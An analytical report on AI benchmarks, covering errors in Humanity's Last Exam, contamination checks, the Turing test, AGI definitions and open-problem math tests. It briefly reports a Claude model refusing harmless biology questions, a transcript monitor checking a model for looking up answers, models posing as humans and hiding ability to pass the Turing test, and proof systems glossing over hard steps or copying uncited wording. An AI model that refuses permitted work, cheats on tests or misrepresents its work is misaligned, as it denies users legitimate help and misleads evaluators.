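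The subjects also differ in how easy the answers are to check. At this level of difficulty, checking an answer can take as much expertise as writing the question. Among the questions that did not pass at first, the reviewers judged 37% of the official answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on around two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

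The team then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only exam. The table's last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
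| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained between 7 and 10 points. No model overtook another, so the errors had not affected how HLE ranked these seven. But they had distorted some of the gaps between models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8.

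The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections, because the model had often been confident in a correct answer that the old key marked wrong.

These gains may be a little too large. AI models proposed some of the repairs, and the system that suggested them had access to earlier answers from other models. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrected key could still favor answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models tested, although Qwen gained less than most of the other models.

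### How the model filter collects wrong answers

Although the contributors to HLE were mostly careful specialists, much of its error rate of 15% or more could come from the model filter, which kept only questions that the models failed. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. The filter therefore kept nearly all the questions with wrong keys, while it removed most of the sound ones.

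Suppose contributors submit 70,000 questions and 4% of them, or 2,800, have wrong answer keys. The models fail all 2,800, along with 15% of the other 67,200, which is 10,080. The filter passes these 12,880 questions, which raises the share with wrong answer keys from 4% to about 22%.

In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *f* is the share of sound questions that the models fail, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

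*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*).

The formula can also be used to work out the initial error rate. With *f* at 15%, an initial error rate of only 2.7% would produce the 15.4% that the organisers estimated. The filter also leaves a higher share of wrong keys as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, the same 4% of questions with wrong keys would make up about 45% of those that remained. Anyone building a harder exam with the same filter and today's models would have to check the answers far more thoroughly than HLE's organisers did.

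The 4% and the 15% are invented for illustration, and the example simplifies the real process. The 70,000 were attempts, not separate questions. The filter also rejects some questions with wrong answer keys, because a model makes the same mistake. Human reviewers then cut the remaining 13,000 questions to 2,500 and must have caught some errors, although five minutes is not long to find a mistake in a graduate-level solution.

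The results from *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation well. If many bad questions were in the exam only because their answer keys were wrong, they should be fairly easy once corrected. All seven models did in fact do better on the corrected questions than on the whole corrected exam. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, got 43.1% of the corrected questions right, against 29.0% of the whole exam. Models helped with the repairs, which could explain part of the difference.

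### The score ceiling

Wrong answers in the key put a ceiling on the score a perfect solver could get. If all the answers in the organisers' 15.4% are wrong, the ceiling is 84.6%. If only half of them are wrong, it is about 92%. In chemistry and biology, the ceiling might be 82% on the organisers' figure or 71% on FutureHouse's.

To score well above the ceiling, a model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key, and knowing more about the subjects would not help it do that. The most likely explanation for such a score would be contamination, meaning that the questions and answers were in the model's training data or that it found them through a search. The *Nature* version of the organisers' paper lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the questions.

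A model could score above the ceiling without contamination. It might have learned the same misconception as the contributor from the same textbook, or guess what a badly worded question was meant to ask. The ceiling is also uncertain by several points, so a score of 87% would be weak evidence of contamination, though a score of 97% would be hard to explain without it.

*HLE-Verified* makes a more direct check possible. A researcher could take questions that have no answer choices and whose original key gives a wrong number, then count how often a model produces that number. A model that does so repeatedly has probably been exposed to the key. This check could detect contamination even in a model that scores well below 85% overall.

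### From 3% to more than half

Scores rose quickly, but the published figures come from different versions of the test. The largest difference is whether the model may use tools, chiefly web search and running code. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes Scale AI's official leaderboard for leaving tools out, and says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the record score. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, uses only the 2,158 questions without images so that it can compare models that cannot read images.

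The table gives scores without tools.

| Model | Score | Questions | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | All | Organisers |
| o1 | 8.0% | All | Organisers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | Text only | Organisers |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | All | Organisers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | All | Organisers |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | All | Organisers |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 48.4% | Not stated here | Google |
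| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (May 2026 leaderboard) | 46.4% | All | Scale AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 55.5% | Text only | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 56.8% | All | Anthropic |

Claude 4 Sonnet came out after HLE and still scored slightly lower than o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so access to the published questions did not guarantee a higher score. Much of the later rise came from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In the *Nature* version, accuracy rose steadily with the length of that working up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then fell. The fall may mean only that models write the most when they are stuck.

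Even scores for a single model can differ by more than ten percentage points. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 46.9% without tools, while the Scale AI leaderboard of 1 May 2026, reproduced in Wikipedia's article on the exam, lists it at 36.2%. Differences in how long the testers let the model reason could explain some of the gap.

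Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's test, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Their combined score at the time was 53%. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the Fable models have strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so some of the refused questions were probably harmless biology questions that looked dangerous.

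Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. Since the questions and answers are public, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss them, according to a digest of its results on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's site. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions reduce the risk of cheating, but a blocklist can cover only known sites.

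A higher score, 74.2%, circulated for Claude Fable 5.2 after its release in November 2026. The score is second-hand and its test conditions are unclear, so it cannot safely be added to the series above.

The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. That was slightly too optimistic for models without tools. Gemini 3 Deep Think was still just short of 50% in February 2026, and the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 46.4% in May. With tools, models passed 50% early. xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy on the text-only questions in July 2025. The main text of the *Nature* version leaves out the forecast.

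### What would count as passing?

HLE has no official pass mark. The best models have passed if half marks are enough, but not if passing means getting close to the 85% that a perfect solver could expect. A score of 56.8% is about two-thirds of that ceiling, and 64.7% is about three-quarters. The reported 74.2% would be nearly nine-tenths.

Many people would instead ask whether the models do better than human experts. Articles often say that experts score around 90%. Voss wrote in November 2026 that experts still outscore the best AI by more than 40 points, which would put experts at roughly 87% or above. That comparison was already out of date, because it treated Claude Opus 4.7 as the best model when others had scored above 50%.

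The 90% doesn't seem to come from any published measurement. The results in the organisers' paper are for AI models, and Steel's registry of benchmarks lists the human score as "N/A". The number may have come from MMLU, whose creators estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, but that is a guess. It is also higher than the 85% ceiling for HLE. If that ceiling is right, experts could score 90% only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

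Anyone measuring a human score would first have to decide which humans to test. A team with a suitable specialist for every question would do far better than any one expert, and the contributors would get almost full marks on their own questions, even where the answer key is wrong. The organisers' audits are the nearest thing to a human test, but the organisers report how often the students still disagreed with the key after discussion, not how many questions the students got right on their own.

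No measurement supports the claim that models remain far below human experts on HLE, or the claim that they have overtaken them. However, the best models almost certainly outdo any single person across the whole range of subjects.

### The exams that came after

The organisers meant HLE to be the last exam of its kind, but they began to change it within months of its release. Scale AI reports that they removed questions the public had reported and replaced some of them from a backup pool. In the revised preprint, they then announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. They wanted researchers to be able to switch to it once errors in the original prevented models from scoring any higher. The team has since launched it, according to Wikipedia.

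HLE-Rolling can be seen as the same exam with updated questions, so it does not clearly refute the name. But an exam that keeps receiving new questions has no last edition. It is also less convenient than a fixed benchmark, because scores from different months are not strictly comparable unless researchers keep retesting old models.

Artificial Analysis has gone further and no longer uses the original HLE in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the exam among its "legacy" evaluations, along with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. HLE's replacement, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10% of the index. Models answer its 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions without tools.

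When this happened, Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% on the original exam was still well below any plausible ceiling. Known errors in the answer key are a likely reason for preferring a smaller set, since 1,000 questions are easier to check than 2,500. If so, errors limited HLE's usefulness before it became too easy for models.

Other groups also kept writing closed-ended exams. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short pieces of code that a program can check. When Artificial Analysis added it to an earlier version of the index, GPT-5.2 had the top score, 11.6%, and several models solved none of the problems. GPT-5.2 was scoring about a third on HLE's text-only questions at the time, so a harder academic exam with checkable answers was still possible. The first version of CritPt is already on the legacy list with HLE, and the index now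 uses the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in the second version.

CritPt covers only physics, so it does not contradict the narrow claim in the organisers' preprint, which was about broad exams. AA-Omniscience, also in the index, is a closer rival. Models answer its 3,000 questions without tools, and it penalises them for answering wrongly instead of admitting that they do not know. It can therefore separate two models with the same accuracy if one guesses wrong more often, whereas HLE records a model's confidence but leaves it out of the main score.

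HLE-Diamond, CritPt and AA-Omniscience make up 35% of the index. Most of the rest consists of longer tasks, such as changing the code of a real software project or automating office work. Some benchmarks now consist entirely of such tasks, including one named Agents' Last Exam. Closed-ended exams are no longer central to this index, though their designers are still finding new things to ask.

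## What would a test need in order to be the last one?

A second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, now has "last" in its name. The word has at least four senses, and a test can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

### Four meanings of "last"

In the plainest sense, a test is the last one if nobody makes another afterwards. This can happen for mundane reasons. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, recall the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs named the objects in photographs. The 2017 contest was the last in a series that began in 2010. But winning it proved only that a program could label photographs. There was a maximum score, and people could still write harder tests of vision.

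A test could also be the last one if passing it proved that a system had every capability that matters. The employment test proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson comes close. It requires machines to be able to do the jobs people are paid for. A system would reach the maximum score when it could do all of those jobs, and employers could grade it because they already judge people's work. People would still create new tests, even if only to compare systems that had passed.

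Another possibility is a test with no maximum score, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026, and a later model could in principle reach 200 or 300. But no score on the index proves that a model can do a particular job. The index also needs a supply of new tests, because it can't separate the best models once they get everything right on all its benchmarks.

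Finally, a test might be the last that humans can write or mark, which is roughly how Mowshowitz defended HLE's name. There are signs that testing AI is becoming harder. In November 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If mathematicians wrote the hardest exam they could without help, it might be their last, but it would cover only mathematics, a model could get full marks on it, and AI systems could write the next one.

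People's ability to write questions and their ability to mark answers also limit a test separately. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers, ask for the factors and check the reply instantly, no matter how much more capable the solver is. There is no comparable way to check an essay on economic policy, so people will probably lose the ability to mark some kinds of work long before others.

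### Why a fixed set of questions cannot be final

A fixed list of questions has four weaknesses: its designers choose questions that are hard for the models of their day, the questions leak, developers train towards them, and a pass shows only that a model can do what the test sampled. These weaknesses are not equally serious, and some have good remedies.

HLE's model filter is the clearest case of choosing questions that current models get wrong. Selecting questions this way guarantees that later scores will rise somewhat, even if models get no better. Suppose two equally good models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the second can answer 100 of the 500 that the first gets wrong. On an exam made only of the questions the first model missed, the first would score 0% and the second 20%.

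In HLE's case this effect probably added only a few points, since DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came too late for most or all of the filtering, scored about 8%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in a single year, which is more than this effect can explain. The weakness comes from the model filter, so a designer who chose questions without looking at current models would avoid it, though the exam might then be too easy from the start.

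Leaks are harder to avoid. Once questions and answers are public, copies spread to web pages that developers collect for training. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends. This helps a good deal, but testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Hidden answers can also leak if a team may submit as often as it likes and keep whatever raises its score. ImageNet's organisers limited submissions for this reason. The Chinese company Baidu got round the limit by using extra accounts, and Raji and colleagues note that it cheated to inflate its marketing claims.

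Keeping an exam private also makes it harder for outsiders to check. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the errors in HLE's answer key because the questions were public. With a private exam, everyone has to trust the owner or an outside auditor, so Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results.

Constantly renewing the questions works better against leaks, since next month's questions can't be in this month's training data. HLE-Rolling is one example, and the owners of some test collections replace whole tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis, in version 4.0 of its index, replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered with less familiar ones. Such replacements keep the index in use, but they mean it is not a fixed test.

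Privacy and renewal do less to prevent developers from training towards the test. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments try to use them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer who cannot see an exam's next questions can still train a model on thousands of similar ones, as a school can drill its pupils on past papers. The model may then become much better at answering exam questions but only slightly better at the subject.

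How much this matters depends on what raises the score. If a model does better on physics questions because it has got better at physics, aiming at the exam has done no harm. Even Raji and colleagues, who severely criticize chasing scores, credit ImageNet with making the modern deep learning movement possible. Goodhart's law also matters little when the result is itself what people want. For example, a drug that cures a disease is valuable no matter how the model that found it was trained.

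A finite sample of questions can support a strong conclusion about a model's error rate. If a model with a true error rate of *p* answers *n* randomly chosen questions, the chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a perfect run on 2,500 questions, an error rate above about 0.12% would be implausible.

But that conclusion covers only the pool from which the questions came. Pollsters can sample voters because they have some idea of who the voters are, but nobody has a list of every intellectual task or an agreed view of how much each should count. More questions from the same pool, even new or secret ones, don't test tasks outside it. This is the most serious of the four weaknesses, and it means that passing a fixed exam can't prove an AI can do every intellectual task.

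A test can be a fixed procedure rather than a fixed list of questions. A driving test follows the same procedure each time, but the roads and traffic vary, and people sensibly call it one test. The Turing test, the most famous test of machine intelligence, also has a fixed procedure and lets the questions vary.

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version usually called the Turing test, the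 interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

Turing chose a question-and-answer format because it could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The interrogator could ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but could not penalise the machine for its looks. This was a good answer to the problem of the pool, at least for anything people can do in writing, because the interrogator can think of tasks on the spot and nobody has to list them in advance.

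Turing saw a strong objection to his imitation game, that a machine might think but lose because it thinks very differently from a person. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing replied that the objection would not matter if a machine could play the game well. On this view, passing is good evidence of intelligence, but failing is not evidence against it.

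Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People often treat this as the pass mark, but it was only a prediction, and his comparison with the game played by a man and a woman is more demanding.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the most careful version of the test so far. In 1,023 games, interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. The character was an introverted young person who knew internet slang, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's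 rate fell to 36%. Even that lower rate fulfils Turing's forecast, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time.

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, which is odd if the aim is imitation. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, because nobody could tell the difference. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have given the right answer in 73% of games, so there was a detectable difference, but people misread it. A system that scores above 50% fits people's idea of a human better than the actual human does.

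The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the work, with a further experiment on 205 people. Dolan reports that even after fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 17% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

Few people concluded that AI testing was finished. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* would not call the test passed until a model did it under further conditions. Bergen offered a better explanation in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. The models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. Turing seems to have anticipated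 this, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low.

To pass, a very capable machine therefore has to hide some of its ability, so the game is a poor measure of capability. The game also has the breadth Turing wanted only if the interrogators ask about a wide range of subjects. Jones and Bergen found that only about 12% of games included questions that probed knowledge or reasoning, and small talk was much more common. Expert interrogators with several hours would set a harder test, but a model could still fail it by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen do not think any single test of intelligence could be decisive.

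### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues make a more general case against single tests. They argue that it is absurd to claim a benchmark can measure general ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects the particular people who assembled it. They compare such a benchmark to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, but its door labelled "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

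Their examples show how arbitrary a benchmark's contents can be. GLUE's creators, who wanted to test "general-purpose" language understanding, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 and narrowed them to about nine tasks, partly based on licences and file formats. ImageNet's creators took their categories from an existing English dictionary database, and 45% of the images came from the United States. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company still called the result an important milestone towards general AI.

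"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that adding more categories to a benchmark does not help, because the fault lies in presenting a dataset as independent of any context. The paper favors benchmarks for specific practical tasks, along with other methods such as audits and close analysis of a system's errors.

This refutes the idea that passing a benchmark could prove every capability that matters, but it is a less convincing reason to think that broad benchmarks measure nothing general. If benchmarks were as unconnected as Grover's rooms, results on one would do little to predict results on the others. Yet Zhu found that a simple average of 11 benchmarks predicted most of the variation on a twelfth. Raji and colleagues wrote before that evidence existed, and they were discussing general skill in vision or language and explicitly set AGI aside.

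They also describe a more legitimate test, whose designers would choose the tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Four years later, Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors tried to do this.

### A battery in place of a single test

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. It appeared nine months after HLE, and several of HLE's organisers contributed to it. The definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built over decades by analysing which mental test scores rise and fall together in people. One standard version of the model lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory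 ones and defined ten domains for machines from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10% of an "AGI score", divided among narrower abilities. In general knowledge, for instance, common sense, science, social science, history and culture are worth 2% each.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
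| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, because it could not keep learning from experience after training. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model read a long record of earlier work. Such workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", can hide a weakness without removing it. An ordinary exam would miss this gap because it doesn't require candidates to remember anything afterward.

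The battery also describes tasks rather than fixing a list of questions, and graders may use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or using similar new ones to catch models trained on the originals. The drawback is that two graders can give the same model different scores.

The scores are now old. In August 2026 the project's official page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original paper's scores in November. Current models would very likely score above 57%, but there seems to be no official figure. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, a co-author of the definition, put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later said that newer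 models had made him more confident in this forecast.

Most of the criticism concerns the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strength in one domain can hide failure in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would have given GPT-5 zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory still gets nine points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say that a model with an overall score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten results.

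Fixing the domains in advance prevents a developer from passing by picking the ones where its model is strong, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. But someone still has to choose how to weight the domains and how to adapt human tests to machines, and the definition doesn't settle whether a model may rely on a person's prompting.

The theory can also miss skills that nearly every adult has to the same degree, because psychologists found these domains by studying how people differ. Keeping a goal in mind through a week of interruptions might partly be such a skill. A battery built on human differences could omit it, even though a machine might lack it. The battery is still better than a list of tasks that colleagues happened to suggest, but even a score of 100% would not prove that a machine has every capability that matters.

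Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for lacking breadth and solid comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those adults each system outperforms on each faculty. They have published no scores for real models.

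A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties has met a harder standard than average human ability. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, though probably still well under half.

### Seven criteria for the later candidates

The weaknesses of these tests suggest seven things to look for in any other candidate. The table applies them to the two main proposals so far.

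| Criterion | What it requires | Turing's imitation game | *A Definition of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at the top | Better systems keep getting better results | None once interrogators can only guess | None above 100% |
| Reliable marking | Competent markers agree | Interrogators go by impressions | Graders may differ |
| Breadth | The tasks cover the abilities in the claim | Any written topic, but mostly small talk in practice | Ten mental domains, no physical skills |
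| Resistance to contamination | Seeing old questions gives little advantage | Good, since interrogators invent their own | Fairly good, since graders can change the questions |
| Human comparison | People do the same tasks under the same conditions | Built in | Weak, according to Burnell and colleagues |
| Cost | Others can afford to repeat the test | Low, with a few hundred volunteers | Moderate, with ten domains to test by hand |
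| Clarity about a pass | Everyone knows beforehand what success would prove | Disputed | Fairly clear, apart from the role of prompting |

Some of these requirements conflict. Broader and more realistic tasks usually cost more and are harder to mark. The importance of each requirement also depends on the sense of "last". A test with no ceiling must measure performance beyond the best humans, where comparison with humans is of little use. A test meant to prove every important capability needs breadth most.

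Clarity is easier to achieve, yet people often neglect it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. They would also have needed to state the conditions of any test they named. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

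## Can open research problems be the final test?

In February 2025 a Hacker News commenter named proving the Riemann hypothesis as one test of AI that would not be an exam. AI proved it in November 2026. By then several groups had built benchmarks from questions that nobody had answered, or whose answers nobody had published.

Open problems avoid much of what goes wrong with a fixed exam. A model cannot memorise an answer that nobody has found, and a contributor cannot leak it. Test setters also don't need to filter out questions that current models can answer, because human experts have already tried the problems and failed. Developers who train their models to do well on open problems end up with solutions that people already wanted.

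A test made of open research problems has no answer key, so its organisers need another way to recognise a correct answer. They can also use each problem only once. After someone publishes a solution, the next model can look it up, and its developers can't show that it would have solved the problem without help.

### Three collections of unsolved problems

*UQ* (2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The subjects range from theoretical computer science to history and science fiction. The researchers used simple rules, AI judges and human reviewers to find clear, difficult questions.

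AI judges also do the first round of marking. They are told to attempt each question themselves, compare their answer with the model's, and accept only an answer whose reasoning and conclusion are completely correct. They must reject partial answers and those that merely report that the problem is open. Human experts then review the accepted answers. In 2025 the judges accepted the best model's answers to 15% of the questions, and people confirmed that some of those answers were right. The method relies on checking being easier than solving, which is often true, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will accept the wrong answer.

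Some of these questions may have gone unanswered only because the right person never saw them. Someone who wants the title of a half-remembered story needs a reader who knows it, and may wait years for one even if the question isn't otherwise hard.

Professional mathematicians have looked harder at the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and records which are open. A problem may be listed as open only because Bloom has not seen a solution. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is a different ability from solving an open problem. The episode also shows that a model's training data can contain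 the answer to a supposedly open problem.

Models soon solved some Erdős problems that really were open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which launched a benchmark of open problems, called these results difficult to interpret because it was unclear how much the problems mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them. Those doubts applied less to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Erdős expected that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than *n*. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, as the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) recounts.

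Epoch AI's benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, tries to settle those questions of importance and effort in advance. Working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board rates their significance. The lowest acceptable grade is "Moderately Interesting". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* adds that a problem qualifies only if a computer can check a solution. Epoch AI writes a program, called a verifier, to check solutions to each problem.

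One example is the search for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. For decades nobody could find one, but a program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

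The verifiers are also for sale, and OpenAI has bought access. Unlimited attempts against the marking program would be a way to cheat on an ordinary exam, but the number of failed attempts matters much less here because any answer that a sound verifier accepts is new mathematics.

However, the verifiers restrict the choice of problems, because they suit questions that ask for an object, such as a matrix or a counterexample, better than questions that call for a theory. The verifiers can also be faulty. By the end of July 2026, the benchmark had 50 problems, and Epoch AI had removed two others because their verifiers might reject a correct solution. It later removed a third because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists.

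### Problems with a secret solution

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors encountered in their own research. They solved the problems but did not publish the proofs or post them online.

A failure on a First Proof problem means that the model couldn't do something a person managed in a few pages, whereas a failure on an open problem may only mean that the problem is beyond everybody or that the conjecture is false. The organisers can also judge the difficulty beforehand, since contributors say how hard they found the problem. The drawbacks are that the solution can leak, a correct answer adds little to human knowledge, and the problems can't be harder than what some person has already solved.

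The project has held three rounds.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wished to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who marked the proofs | Volunteers in an online discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
| Problems solved by the best system | No official figure | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
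| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |

The first round was mainly a trial of the method. Harvard University reports that some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check and the organisers often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had helped the AI. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the number of problems solved at "maybe eight", but said the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. A mistake deep in a tedious calculation can take an expert days to find.

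*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and not to discuss their problems with AI systems unless the provider would keep no data. The organisers also tried the candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the final ten. This step resembles HLE's model filter, but it shaped the test much less because the organisers discarded only two candidates at this stage.

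At least two referees marked each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, the usual standard of a mathematics journal. Some proofs were borderline, so *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave the best system's score as six or seven. That system, ProofCouncil, is a harness, meaning software that calls AI models many times and has them check each other's work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model at its core, solved four or five problems without the harness.

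The referees' comments are more informative than the scores. The systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording and even labels from a paper by the problem's author without citing it. One system solved a problem about random processes by a new route that impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

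By October, ProofCouncil had solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The only system built on a model with downloadable weights solved none. This time a wrong proof lost marks, so a system that was stuck could score better by submitting nothing. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the rounds into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

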